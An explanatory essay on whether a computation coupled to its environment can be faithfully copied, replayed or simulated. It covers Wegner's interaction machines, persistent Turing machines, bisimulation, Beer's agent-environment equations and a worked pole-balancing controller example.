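# Can a computation that depends on its environment be faithfully copied or simulated?

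## What does it mean to copy, replay or simulate a computation?

A computation turns inputs into outputs by fixed rules. A payroll program takes all its input at the start, processes it and stops. An autopilot, or an AI agent that operates a computer, keeps receiving input while it runs, and its actions affect the input it receives next. Since the 1990s computer scientists have disagreed about whether a program that runs by itself can reproduce this second kind of computation. One side holds that the surroundings are part of the computation, so a program separated from them is not the same computation. The other side answers that such a system is software, which anyone can copy exactly because it consists of digits. Developers of AI systems rely on some answer to this question whenever they duplicate a model, restore an agent from a backup or test one in a simulated setting.

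Part of the disagreement arises because "copy", "replay" and "simulate" cover several different operations. A very small machine is enough to show how they differ.

### A controller and five stand-ins for it

A pole is hinged at its foot to a cart, and a controller keeps it from falling by moving the cart. A hundred times a second, a sensor measures the pole's tilt, the controller calculates a push, and a motor applies that push to the cart. If the pole leans right, the cart has to move right to get underneath it. How hard to push depends on both the tilt and how it is changing. A pole now at two degrees is falling if it was at one degree a moment ago, but if it was at three, it is on its way back up and needs a weaker push. So the controller keeps the previous reading and compares it with the new one.

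The controller's program is the rule that turns readings into pushes. The controller's state is all the information inside it that, together with future inputs, fixes its future outputs or their probabilities. Here the state is a single number, the previous reading. The control-engineering text *State-Variable Concepts* defines state in nearly the same way, as the smallest set of variables that, together with later inputs, determines the system's later behavior. A course text from Saylor Academy explains why engineers use state. A mapping from the machine's entire input history to its current output could also describe it, but that mapping becomes unmanageable as the history grows. The state holds the part of the history that still matters.

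The environment is everything outside the controller that sends it inputs or is changed by its outputs, which here means the pole, the cart and the draughts in the room. The controller and environment are coupled, meaning that each affects the other. For example, each push changes the tilt that the sensor measures next. Engineers call this two-way coupling a closed loop. In an open loop, the inputs follow a schedule set in advance, regardless of what the system does.

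A standalone program gets all its input before it starts. An interactive program, such as the pole controller's, receives inputs and gives outputs as it runs, and keeps a state between them. Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy make much the same distinction between machines that deliver a final output after a finite run and machines that continuously react to outside events.

Suppose now that someone asks for a copy of it. Five different things might arrive:

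1. its code, with nothing in memory;
2. its code together with its present state;
3. a recording of the pushes it made during one run;
4. a simulation, inside one computer, of the controller and the pole together;
5. another controller, built differently, that behaves alike.

The word "copy" best fits a second system that has the same program and state as the original and can respond to new inputs. If it takes control of the real cart halfway through a run, it continues from where the original stopped.

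A copy of the code alone gets its first push wrong because it compares the tilt with an empty memory. From the next reading on, it has a real previous reading and applies the rule as the original would, but the wrong push has already moved the cart. Many other controllers also keep a running total of past tilts to counteract a steady wind. If such a controller were restarted with the total at zero and given the same readings as the original, it would push differently for as long as it ran.

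Sending the recorded pushes to the motor is a replay. The motor's movements then don't depend on the tilt, so the pole stays up only as long as the new run hardly differs from the old one. In the simulation of controller and pole, the controller pushes a simulated pole and sends nothing to the motor. The simulation is a standalone program because it receives the starting tilt and the modelled draughts (or a rule for generating them) before it starts.

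### Three standards of faithfulness

Whether a copy, replay or simulation is faithful depends on what has to match the original. The standard that sounds strictest is a bit-for-bit match, where the stored digits are the same. Another standard requires the same outputs for every possible sequence of inputs. A weaker one requires only that, for every sequence of inputs, each possible output has the same probability.

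| Stand-in | Bit for bit | Same response to every input | Same probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | Program yes, state no | Not until its state agrees | Not until its state agrees |
| Code with state | Yes | Yes, if nothing is left to chance and the hardware does the same arithmetic | Yes, on equivalent hardware |
| Recording of pushes | Only the pushes of one run | No | No |
| Simulation of controller and pole | Possible for the controller; the pole has no bits to match | No, it takes no readings from outside | Only over whole runs, if the modelled draughts have the right odds |
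| Look-alike controller | No | Possible | Possible |

The standards cannot be ranked simply from weakest to strongest. Suppose the designer adds a tiny random jitter to every push to keep the wheels from sticking. If the jitter comes from electrical noise, two controllers with identical bits will push differently on identical readings, and only the probabilities of their pushes will match. If it comes from a pseudo-random generator, which computes random-looking numbers from a stored starting number, the generator's current number is part of the state, and a copy that includes it will repeat every push exactly.

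A look-alike can fail the first standard and pass the second. If the sensor distinguishes 200 tilts, there are 40,000 possible pairs of readings. A table that lists the right push for each pair matches the original controller (the one without jitter) on every input, yet shares no code with it. *Simulation Quantization* (Wolman, 2015) calls a simulation "extensive" when its inputs and outputs agree with the original's, and "intensive" when the inner workings agree too. Wolman reads the physicist David Deutsch's "perfect" simulation as extensive, because it matches the distributions of inputs and outputs, and Richard Feynman's "exact" simulation as intensive, because Feynman wanted a computer that does exactly what nature does. Wolman's own definition requires the inner evolution to match, as accurately as the case demands. That sense is more useful, and under it the table does not simulate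 the controller, even though no test of its pushes would reveal the difference.

A tester also can't always recover a missing state from outside. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* describes the mathematician Edward Moore's proof that there is a machine whose starting state no experiment can reveal, even though any two of its states can be told apart by some input string. The string that separates one pair of states drives another pair into the same state, and after that no further input can show which of the two the machine started in. An experimenter may learn which state the machine ended in, but copying the starting state requires reading the machine's memory.

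### Agents outside their world and agents made of it

The discussion so far assumed that the controller has one input wire and one output wire. In *Embedded Agency*, an informal survey of open problems in the theory of agents, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask what happens when an agent's inputs and outputs aren't defined in advance. Their first character, Alexei, plays a video game, which he observes only through the screen and affects only by pressing buttons. The game is therefore a function from button presses to pixels. Alexei can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic".

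Emmy, the other character in "Embedded Agency", is inside the world she is trying to change. She has no function to feed inputs to, because her choice of action is itself a fact about the environment that contains her. "Embedded Agency" lists four features of agents like her: they have no well-defined input and output channels, they are smaller than their environment, they can reason about and improve themselves, and they are made of the same kind of parts as everything else.

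The pole controller resembles Alexei on a circuit diagram, but the actual chip is in Emmy's position because it rides on the cart and shares a battery with the motor. A hard push that drains the battery may corrupt the stored reading, which is an input the diagram doesn't show.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, give a condition under which the diagram is right. Their worlds resemble Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent in such a world is a pattern in a finite patch of cells, and the patch's next state depends on its current state and on the ring of cells around it, its boundary. They prove that if, over some number of steps, the boundary of the agent's internal cells coincides with the cells that serve as its input, then the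 agent fits the ordinary picture of a system with an internal state, acting on an environment that it partly observes. Alexei's channels are part of the set-up, but for an embedded system somebody has to show that such channels exist, and engineers put chips in shielded cases with regulated power largely to ensure that they do. Where they don't, a copy that receives only the sensor's readings lacks some of the original's inputs and may respond differently.

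Copying an agent can make its input and output channels unclear. Demski and Garrabrant note that a large enough environment may contain other copies of the agent. If two copies of Emmy, their example robot, run the same code and have had the same experiences, they will make the same decision, and it becomes unclear whether Emmy should treat her choice as controlling one robot or two. They write that the answer depends on where she draws the boundary around herself.

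### When a physical process counts as running a program

A chip is a piece of silicon with changing voltages, while a program is abstract, so to say that two chips run the same controller, we need an account of how silicon and program correspond. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2014), in *When does a physical system compute?*, base theirs on how physicists test a theory. Physicists can let a system run and then describe its final state, or they can describe its initial state and calculate the final one. If both routes give the same result, the diagram of these four steps "commutes". No laboratory achieves exact agreement, so Horsman and colleagues require only that the two results differ by less than some margin ε, which depends on the purpose.

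Computing uses the same diagram in the other direction. To add 01 and 10, a user encodes the numbers as high and low voltages, lets the hardware change the voltages, and decodes the result as 11. The user trusts the diagram instead of doing the abstract sum. Horsman and colleagues therefore require a well-tested theory of the device, a way to encode and decode, at least one basic operation, and diagrams that commute for untested starting states.

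Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, put the core of this into one line. Let $f$ be the physical evolution from time $t$ to time $t'$, let $g$ be the evolution of the abstract machine, and let $\varphi(y)$ be the set of physical states that stand for the abstract state $y$, with no overlap between the sets for different $y$. The physical system emulates the machine if

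$$f(t,t',\varphi(y)) \subseteq \varphi(g(t,t',y)).$$

This means that if a system starts in any physical state that represents $y$ and evolves according to physics, its resulting state represents the result of applying the program to $y$. Many different arrangements of electrons represent the same stored tilt, and it doesn't matter which one occurs. A second chip with different voltages and its own $\varphi$ can run the same program. The definition also extends to machines with random steps, such as the jittering controller.

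The mapping has to hold for transitions because a mapping of states alone is too easy to find. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open system, such as a rock, goes through the steps of every finite automaton. His theorem, as quoted in *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013), concerns automata without input and output. Such an automaton only runs through a list of states, and each state in the list can be paired with one of the rock's successive conditions. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) extends the point to machines that take input. Once the input over some period is known, the branching diagram of what the machine would do in each case reduces to a single list, which a rock or a simple counter can also match.

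The recorded pushes are such a list. They match the controller's pushes at every tick of one run, but they don't specify what it would have done if the pole had leaned the other way. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) sets out the usual reply to Putnam, that a physical process implements a computation only if the mapping also holds for cases that did not occur. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) adds that the physical states must realize the abstract ones robustly, and a rock lacks the organization to do this.

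Even these demands may be too weak. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a recent result by Sutter and colleagues showing that if any mapping is allowed, then under minimal conditions every neural network implements every algorithm, even when the causal requirements are included. The mapping itself then does the computing. Wolpert and Korbel propose limiting how much computation the encoding and decoding may take, for instance to polynomial time in the length of the input. They also show that one physical system can carry infinitely many computations under different mappings, so anyone who claims to have copied "the" computation in a brain or a chip needs to specify which one.

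### The two positions

The case against copying starts from the feedback loop between the controller and the pole. A standalone program needs its whole input before it starts, but the controller's whole input does not exist yet, because tomorrow's tilts depend on pushes it has still to make and on draughts nobody can list. The controller and the pole together keep the pole up, so a copy of the controller alone leaves out part of the system. In *The Paradigm Shift from Algorithms to Interaction* (1996), the computer scientist Peter Wegner gave the best-known version of this argument. He claims that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a standalone program, can reproduce the behaviour of a machine that takes input as it runs. He grants that a system becomes algorithmic again once its surroundings are included in it and closed to outside input, so his claim concerns systems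 that stay open. Geoffrey Hinton's "mortal computation", learned knowledge that cannot be separated from the hardware that learned it, is the basis for a second argument against copying, which concerns the machine's hardware instead of its surroundings.

The case for copying is that everything in the controller that affects its future pushes is in its program and state, and both are finite strings of digits. If the strings are copied and the sensor is connected, the copy will respond to any tilt as the original would have, including tilts nobody foresaw. The draughts were never part of the controller, so a file without them is still complete. Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, compares the opposing argument to the discovery that Turing machines cannot toast bread, which is true but which nobody had denied. On this view, the surroundings can be simulated too. Deutsch's principle,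 which Wolman quotes, holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any physical system that can exist with finite means, and that includes the pole, the cart and the air in the room. The argument is even shorter for a trained neural network, because its weights, the numbers it has learned, are already a file.

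## Can a standalone program do everything an interactive one does?

In 1997, Wegner made his fullest case that a standalone program cannot do everything an interactive one does. He compared interactive systems with the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936 and modelled on a person calculating with pencil and squared paper. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, each blank or marked with a symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. Its control unit has a finite number of settings, and for each setting and symbol, a rule determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which setting comes next. The user writes the input on the tape, starts the machine, waits for it to halt and then reads the answer from the tape. Nobody has found a step-by-step method of calculation that a Turing machine cannot carry out, and the Church–Turing thesis is the claim that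 none exists.

### Wegner's argument

A Turing machine receives no input while it runs. It reads only symbols that were on the tape at the start or that it wrote there itself. Many tasks don't fit this pattern. One of Wegner's examples is driving home from work, because a driver can't observe all the traffic before setting off. He therefore proposed "interaction machines", which are Turing machines with added actions for receiving input and sending output as they run.

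Wegner concluded that no Turing machine can behave as an interaction machine does. A Turing machine starts from a finite tape, and no finite tape can hold everything an interaction machine will receive. However long the tape is, whoever supplies the inputs (Wegner calls this party an adversary) can send one more symbol than it contains.

Wegner also argued from the number of possible inputs. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more infinite input streams than whole numbers, so no list can contain them all. He took this to show that nobody can completely describe the behaviour of an interaction machine.

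Both arguments are right about the inputs, but a program can contain the rule for responding to an input without containing the input, as Wegner's own simplest example shows. His "interactive identity machine" is a one-line program that repeatedly reads a message and sends it back out. It responds correctly to every one of those streams, even though no list can contain them all.

Wegner, by contrast, claimed that this echo machine's behaviour is richer than that of any Turing machine, because it can pass on the output of any Turing machine, or any person, connected to it. For example, a person who knows no chess can play two masters at once, taking black against one and white against the other, by copying each master's moves onto the other board. The masters are really playing each other, so the novice either wins one game and loses the other or draws both. An echo machine could do the same.

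The echo program's skill at chess comes from the masters whose moves it relays. An exact copy placed between two beginners would play like a beginner. The example shows that we may learn little about what a system achieves from its program alone, but not that the program is hard to copy.

### A Turing machine that remembers

Wegner's argument was informal. In *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, written for students on a course, a University of Edinburgh lecturer pointed out that claiming interactive machines are strictly more powerful than algorithms requires a formal definition of both and a proof. The lecturer noted that Wegner had neither defined interactive systems nor given the proof.

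*Persistence as a Form of Interaction* (Goldin and Wegner, 1998) then introduced the persistent Turing machine, which covers systems with a single stream of inputs. *Turing Machines, Transition Systems, and Interaction* (Goldin, Smolka and Wegner, 2001) worked out a version with an input tape, an output tape and a work tape. When an input arrives, the machine calculates, writes an output and stops. For the next input, the output tape is blank again, but the work tape keeps its contents. One such round is a "macrostep". Between macrosteps, the contents of the work tape are the machine's whole state.

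Erkens, in *The Turing machine model extended with interaction*, illustrates this with an answering machine. If we write $f(x, w) = (y, w')$ for a macrostep that takes input $x$ and work tape $w$ to output $y$ and work tape $w'$, three rules describe it completely:

$$f(\text{record } m,\, w) = (\text{ok},\, wm)$$
$$f(\text{play},\, w) = (w,\, w)$$
$$f(\text{erase},\, w) = (\text{done},\, \text{blank})$$

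Its program stays the same from the first call to the last, while its state grows with every message that a caller leaves.

Goldin, Smolka and Wegner proved that persistent Turing machines correspond exactly to what they call interactive transition systems. Such a system has a set of states, including a starting state, and a set of transitions of the form "in state $s$, on input $x$, output $y$ and move to state $s'$". An ordinary program must be able to generate all the transitions. To translate a persistent machine into a transition system, one treats each possible content of the work tape as a state and each macrostep as a transition. Transition systems can also be translated into persistent machines.

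This theorem is more useful to Wegner's opponents than to Wegner. A transition system specifies the response to each possible input in each possible state, but not which inputs will come. It therefore completely describes an interactive machine without describing its environment.

A second theorem shows that some persistent machines behave in ways that no "amnesic" machine can reproduce. An amnesic machine starts every macrostep with a blank work tape. One persistent machine it cannot reproduce is the latch, which outputs the first bit of its previous input, or 1 if there is no previous input. Given 1, 0, 0, 1, the latch outputs 1, 1, 0, 0. Its second and third inputs are both 0 but require different outputs, and an amnesic machine cannot tell them apart because it keeps no record of the previous input.

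Goldin, Smolka, Attie and Sonderegger (2004) proved both results again in the journal version. They added the hypothesis that persistent Turing machines capture everything we would intuitively call sequential interactive computation. They modelled this hypothesis on the Church–Turing thesis. Both link a precise definition to an informal idea, so neither has a proof.

Goldin and Wegner call persistent machines "more expressive" than Turing machines in a sense taken from the computer scientist Robin Milner, which concerns the behaviour an observer can see. They prove this by comparing a machine that keeps its memory between inputs with one that loses it. The proof contains no example of a calculation that Turing machines cannot do. An ordinary Turing machine can produce the latch's output, since it can start with 1, 0, 0, 1 on its tape and write 1, 1, 0, 0.

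Goldin, Smolka and Wegner argue that in general nobody can know the latch's whole input stream before the latch starts, because the environment produces the stream during the exchange. They are anticipating the objection that the latch could receive all its input in advance.

### A tape of every keystroke

In *Are there new models of computation*, Cockshott and Michaelson (2007) deal with unknown inputs by waiting until they have all been recorded. They imagine a computer of Turing's day with a teletype, a keyboard device that could punch each keystroke into paper tape and could also read such a tape in place of typing. The computer begins with a simple learning program, and a teacher at the keyboard trains it to do more complicated things while the teletype punches every keystroke. At the end of the computer's working life, somebody feeds the tape to a second, identical computer with the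 same initial program. The second computer passes through the same states and produces the same outputs, although all its input was on tape before it started.

Since every real computer runs for a finite time, every actual exchange could leave such a tape. The argument assumes that the computer is deterministic and that the tape records everything that affects the program, which may include timing. Wegner distinguishes adversaries who choose only what to send from those who also choose when to send it, and notes that the history of an interest-bearing bank account needs a time on every entry.

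The keystroke tape is consistent with Wegner's claim that for every finite tape, some exchange goes beyond it. Cockshott and Michaelson claim that for every finished exchange, some tape holds its inputs, and both claims are true. Their tape exists only once the exchange is over, so it can't help anyone who needs a response to the next keystroke. Whether a recording can replace a live environment in practice is a matter for experiment. Unlike the tape, the learning program was complete before the teacher typed anything, and the second computer needed no other program.

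Cockshott and Michaelson also show that a small change turns an ordinary Turing machine into a persistent one. Their example is a machine with separate input, output and work tapes that marks the end of each answer with a special symbol and then halts. If its rules are changed so that it returns to its starting state instead of halting, it becomes a persistent Turing machine. After each answer it reads more of the input tape, and its work tape still holds the results of earlier calculations. They conclude that persistent machines are a subclass of Turing machine programs, namely ones that don't terminate.

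Wegner could object that somebody still has to write on the input tape while the machine runs, which his definition of a Turing machine rules out. This is a fair objection, but it is about how the input arrives. The altered machine has the same kind of rules as the original and uses the same number of settings, not counting the halting one, so any method that can copy the original program can also copy the altered one.

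Prasse and Rittgen (1998), in *Why Church's thesis still holds*, traced much of the dispute to the word "computability". They argued that Wegner's definition differs markedly from the classical one and that the thesis still holds. Ekdahl argued in 1999 that interactive computing does not supersede Church's thesis, and Cockshott and Michaelson refer readers to his criticism of Wegner before adding their own. A more recent paper from the other side of the dispute, *We should only expect to find the Computational Mind beyond the scope of the Church Turing Thesis*, treats the thesis as applying only to Turing computability, so more expressive models, including interactive machines, fall outside it and do not refute it.

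Wegner's critics also say he misdescribed the classical theory. Cockshott and Michaelson point to Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, in which a computer interacts with a person by exchanging typed messages. Turing described that computer much as he had described his 1936 machine, as doing what a person could do by following fixed rules with an unlimited supply of paper. The Edinburgh lecturer mentions "lazy lists", a data structure that ends in a function for producing further items when a program needs them, and this function can fetch the items from outside. Aaronson adds that theorists who accept Turing's notion of computation have spent decades studying interactive proofs and multi-party cryptographic protocols.

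As evidence for the claim that interaction extends what machines can compute, Cockshott and Michaelson ask for a problem that the new machine can decide and a Turing machine cannot. They also require that the new machine be physically possible to build. The best-known candidate is the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Turing proved that no Turing machine can do this in every case. Neither the latch nor the answering machine helps solve it, and the echo machine would help only if someone connected it to a device that already had the answers.

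### What a closed machine cannot produce

Cockshott and Michaelson partly agree with Wegner on one point. They use the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's measure of information, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string of digits. A million zeros contain very little information because a short program can print them, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly contains about a million bits, since no program much shorter than the record is likely to reproduce it.

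Suppose a new computer has a blank disk, a start-up chip that holds $2^{19}$ (524,288) bits, and nothing connected to it, not even a keyboard. Cockshott and Michaelson calculate that however long it runs, the total information on its disk and in all its output cannot exceed $2^{19}+1$ bits. The extra bit records whether the blank disk was all zeros or all ones. (Strictly, the description must also include when the disk and output were recorded, which adds perhaps 60 bits for a machine that has run for a billion billion steps.) A one-terabyte disk has room for about fifteen million times as much. The computer can fill that disk with digits that look like noise, but anyone with the chip could regenerate them.

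Once the computer has a keyboard or a network connection, the limit no longer applies, because each input can carry information that the chip didn't contain. Over the years, the disk fills up with this information. Cockshott and Michaelson accept that the distinction between Turing machines and interaction machines has "some practical validity" to the extent that it matches the distinction between computers without such a connection and computers with one.

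So a program cannot generally be used to work out the inputs it will receive. Predicting the draughts that will disturb the pole requires information from outside the controller, such as a model of the room's air. Simulating the source of the inputs is a separate problem from copying the system that receives them.

### A table of every response

Wegner's adversary looks formidable because it can wait for each output before choosing the next input. A small case shows how little this matters. Suppose that a machine receives one of two inputs, 0 or 1, at each step, that it runs for ten steps, and that it leaves nothing to chance. After one step there are two possible input histories, after two steps there are four, and after ten there are 1,024. In all, the number of histories to which the machine may have to respond is

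$$2 + 4 + 8 + \dots + 2^{10} = 2^{11} - 2 = 2{,}046.$$

A table with 2,046 rows can therefore state the machine's response to everything that could possibly happen to it. For the first two steps of the latch, with single bits as inputs, the table looks like this:

| Inputs so far | Output now |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 |

If each output is a single bit, the full ten-step table takes 2,046 bits, about a quarter of a kilobyte. A standalone program can calculate it before the exchange begins by running the machine on each history. The adversary can then choose its inputs however it likes, even in reaction to the outputs, because each choice only selects a row already in the table. Nobody knows beforehand which ten rows the exchange will use.

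A table of histories soon becomes too large to use. For a hundred steps, it needs about $2.5 \times 10^{30}$ rows. The pole controller, which takes one of 200 possible readings a hundred times a second, would need more than $10^{23}$ rows for its first tenth of a second. A table with one row for each combination of state and input can be much smaller, because it doesn't need a separate row for every history that might have led to that state. The pole controller can run indefinitely on a table of this kind with 40,000 rows, one for each pair of readings. The latch, whose inputs are single bits, needs only four.

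Even the shorter kind of table can't describe the answering machine, because the machine's tape can grow forever, which gives it an unlimited number of states. But its three rules still cover every case. If there is no time limit, a finite table of histories can't cover the exchange either. Of these descriptions, only a finite program is always available.

Unlimited time also makes it harder to compare two machines by watching them. Goldin, Smolka and Wegner describe a series of counters that ignore their inputs. The tenth counter outputs 1 ten times and then 0 forever, and the eleventh outputs 1 eleven times and then 0 forever, so their first ten outputs are identical. For a test of any length, two counters in the series agree throughout and differ at the next step.

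Chance makes it even harder to identify a machine by testing it. Suppose that a machine privately picks a whole number when it starts, outputs that many 1s and then outputs only 0s. A second machine can either do the same or output 1s for ever. Any finite record from either machine could have come from the other. Only an endless run of 1s would reveal the difference, and no tester can observe one in full. Copying the program avoids this difficulty, because an exact copy has the same possible behaviours at every step, including steps that nobody will ever observe.

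Wegner later made a much stronger claim. In *Computational Completeness of Interaction Machines and Turing Machines*, Wegner, Eberbach and Burgin (2012) proved that a new type of interaction machine can recognise any set of words, including sets that no Turing machine can recognise. The proof depends on an infinite table of the words in the set, built as an endless series of very simple machines, one for each word. Each machine accepts its own word and passes any other word to the next machine, so every word in the set eventually reaches the machine that accepts it.

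Each machine in the line is simple and has no access to uncomputable information, as Wegner and colleagues stress, but the line as a whole is a list of the right answers. If no Turing machine can recognise the set, no program can generate that list, so nobody could specify which machines to build, let alone build infinitely many. The proof doesn't apply to interactive systems with finite programs, such as autopilots or AI agents.

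### Two vending machines

The machines discussed so far have mostly been deterministic, and two deterministic machines behave the same if they give the same responses to every input. For a nondeterministic machine, even a complete list of what can happen may not show how it behaves when something interacts with it.

Two vending machines sell tea and coffee for one coin. In the first, the coin unlocks both buttons and the customer presses one. In the second, the coin unlocks one button at random, and the other does nothing. Both machines allow exactly two sequences of events, "coin, tea" and "coin, coffee", so either sequence could appear in either machine's sales records. But a customer who wants coffee can notice the difference, because the second machine sometimes takes the coin and then offers only tea.

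Computer scientists use a stricter comparison, called bisimulation, to tell such machines apart. It pairs states of one machine with states of the other, and the two starting states must form a pair. From any pair, each machine must be able to match any action the other can take next, and the states they reach must also form a pair. In symbols, if $R$ is the pairing and $s\,R\,t$, then for every step $s \xrightarrow{a} s'$ there must be a step $t \xrightarrow{a} t'$ with $s'\,R\,t'$, and the same must hold with the two machines exchanged.

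The vending machines fail this test. Suppose the second machine takes a coin and unlocks only tea. The first machine can match that step only by taking a coin and unlocking both buttons. The two resulting states would have to form a pair, but the customer can get coffee only from the first machine. So no pairing works, and the machines are not bisimilar.

Goldin, Smolka and Wegner give a formal example with the same structure. On input 0, one of their systems outputs 1 and enters either a state that accepts only 0 or a state that accepts only 1. The other outputs 1 and enters a single state that accepts both. The two systems produce the same set of input–output streams but are not bisimilar. If machines accept every input in every state and have only one possible output and next state for each input, matching streams are enough to make them bisimilar.

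This means you can't always tell which system to copy from a record of what it has done, even if the record contains every possible sequence. A look-alike built from the sales records could be either vending machine. If the records also included button presses that did nothing, they would identify the second machine. A second system with the same program and state passes the test automatically, because each state can be paired with itself.

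Bisimulation is also a fair standard for judging whether one interactive machine can replace another. In *Reactive Turing Machines*, Baeten, Luttik and van Tilburg study machines that can send and receive symbols at every step. They show that one such machine can reproduce the behaviour of several that communicate with one another, under a form of bisimulation that disregards internal steps. One machine can therefore replace two that are each other's environment, handling their communication internally. The Edinburgh lecturer similarly argued against Wegner that two interacting agents modelled together are algorithmic even by Wegner's account, and that leaving one out changes the model's boundary but not the agents.

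### One program for every input

A standalone program can do the work of an interactive one if something outside it keeps a list of all the inputs so far. When a new input arrives, this outside mechanism adds it to the list and starts the standalone program, which runs the interactive program from the beginning on the whole list and returns only the last output. Each run is standalone because its input is complete before it starts. The method is wasteful, since a hundred responses take 5,050 macrosteps instead of 100. But if the interactive program makes no random choices, the responses are exactly right, whatever the environment does.

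A single run of a standalone program can't do everything an interactive program does, and to that extent Wegner was right. The run takes no input after it starts, so it can't react to anything that nobody knew at that point. But it fails because it lacks input, and an interactive program would fail without input too. For example, a controller that balances a pole can't keep it upright with its sensor unplugged.

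The strongest result in favour of copying comes from the theory that Goldin and Wegner began. Turing had shown that a universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine from a coded description of it. Erkens explains that persistent machines have a universal machine too. Its first input consists of another persistent machine's code and the contents of that machine's work tape. It then responds to each new input as the other machine would, and runs forever without responding whenever the other machine would. The code is the program, and the contents of the work tape are the state. Both are finite strings, and together they are enough to continue an exchange with an environment that the universal machine has no information about.

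A copy of Cockshott and Michaelson's computer would be untrained without the second string, because the teacher's lessons cannot be computed from the initial program. A copy that includes the string could take its next lesson from the same teacher or a different one.

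## Can a recording replace the live environment?

The keystroke tape was a complete record, and it was played to an identical computer. Most recordings are less complete, and people usually play them to something slightly different from the original, such as a pole that starts at another angle or a new version of a program. The effect depends on whether the recording replaces the system, by sending its recorded outputs to the environment, or replaces the environment, by sending recorded inputs to the system. Engineers also build new systems by fitting them to recordings of old ones.

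### Beer's two equations

The claim that a system can't be separated from its surroundings has a well-known mathematical form, due to the computer scientist Randall Beer. Beer (1995), in *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on Agent-Environment Interaction*, describes an agent and its environment as two dynamical systems, each with a state and a rule for how that state changes. If $x_A$ is the agent's state and $x_E$ the environment's, then in simplified form

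$$\dot{x}_A = A(x_A,\, S(x_E)), \qquad \dot{x}_E = E(x_E,\, M(x_A)).$$

The dot means "rate of change". The function $S$ turns the state of the environment into what the agent senses, and $M$ turns the state of the agent into what it does. Each equation contains the other's variable, so in general neither can be solved alone. Together they form one larger system that needs no outside input, so its future follows from its starting state. A behaviour such as walking is a path through the states of this larger system, so Beer attributes it to the agent and environment together. *Exploring the Landscapes of "Computing"* (2020) traces models of this kind back to the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's 1952 work.

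*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) analyses a simulated agent that slides left and right while objects fall towards it. The agent has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven rays measure the distance to the object, and fourteen simulated neurons connect the rays to two motors. Beer set the connection strengths by artificial evolution, and the best agent scored an average of 97.08% over 10,000 random trials. It first centres the object in its view and then scans back and forth across it, which probably accentuates a difference in shape that the seven rays can barely detect.

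To find out when the agent decides, Beer swapped the falling circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at different moments. The agent was largely committed to catching a circle during its first scan, uncommitted during later scans, and settled only when the catch was nearly complete, so there was no single moment of decision. Beer also held objects at a fixed height and let the agent move beneath them. At the closest distance it centred the diamond and avoided the circle, the reverse of what it does when they fall. Someone who tested the agent only with stationary objects at that distance would conclude that it catches diamonds. In a normal trial, the agent has already centred a circle or moved away from a diamond before the object comes that close.

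So catching circles is a behaviour of the network and the falling object together, but the network can still be copied on its own. Beer's whole example consists of sixteen equations, one for each of the fourteen neurons and two for the object's position relative to the agent, and anyone who has the evolved connection strengths can run it again. If the neurons are copied with their current states and placed under the same object, the copy will finish the catch.

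In *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer calls the whole brain-body-environment system, rather than the brain alone, the proper unit of analysis for studying minds. Keijzer (1996), in *Behavioral systems interpreted as autonomous agents and as coupled dynamical systems*, thought the idea important but not yet developed enough to replace the older view of cognition. This disagreement doesn't affect copying, because the function $A$ is the same wherever one draws the boundary of the mind.

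### The same pushes for a second pole

For a pole on a cart, a short calculation shows what happens when a recording replaces one of Beer's two equations. Weinstein (2025), in *G-systems and 4E Cognitive Science*, sets out the version of the scheme in which time advances in steps, which is standard in control theory: the agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent senses the result and updates its own state. To keep the arithmetic short, let the controller use only the current tilt, so that it has no memory. Let $x(t)$ be the tilt in degrees at step $t$ and $u(t)$ the effect of the push:

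$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t), \qquad u(t) = -0.7\,x(t).$$

Left alone, the pole's tilt grows by a fifth at each step. With the controller, the tilt halves at each step, because $1.2 - 0.7 = 0.5$. A pole that starts at 1 degree goes to 0.5, then 0.25, and the pushes are −0.7, −0.35, −0.175 and so on. Suppose somebody records these pushes.

A second, identical pole starts at 1.01 degrees. If a live copy of the controller balances it, its tilt halves at each step too, and so does the gap between the two poles. If the motor plays back the recorded pushes instead, both poles receive the same $u(t)$. Subtracting one pole's equation from the other's removes the push and leaves only the gap $e(t)$:

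$$e(t+1) = 1.2\,e(t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e(t) = 0.01 \times 1.2^t.$$

| Step | Gap with a live copy (degrees) | Gap with recorded pushes (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.062 |
| 25 | 0.0000000003 | 0.95 |

By step 38 the gap exceeds ten degrees, although every recorded push is exact. Lining up the poles more carefully at the start delays this only slightly. To keep the gap under one degree for 100 steps, the two starting tilts would have to agree to about a hundred-millionth of a degree, and the air would have to be still. If draughts that were absent from the first run tip the second pole by 0.01 degrees at every step, always in the same direction, the live copy keeps their combined effect below 0.02 degrees. With the recorded pushes, the effect reaches 4.7 degrees after 25 steps.

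The replay fails because small differences grow in this environment. Coupling alone would not make it fail. Suppose the pole hung downwards in thick oil and, without any push, a tilt shrank to 0.8 of its size at each step. The gap under recorded pushes would then be 0.00004 degrees after 25 steps. A player piano can repeat a pianist's key presses on another instrument for much the same reason. A slightly different string doesn't make the next note worse, but the paper roll cannot follow a singer who slows down.

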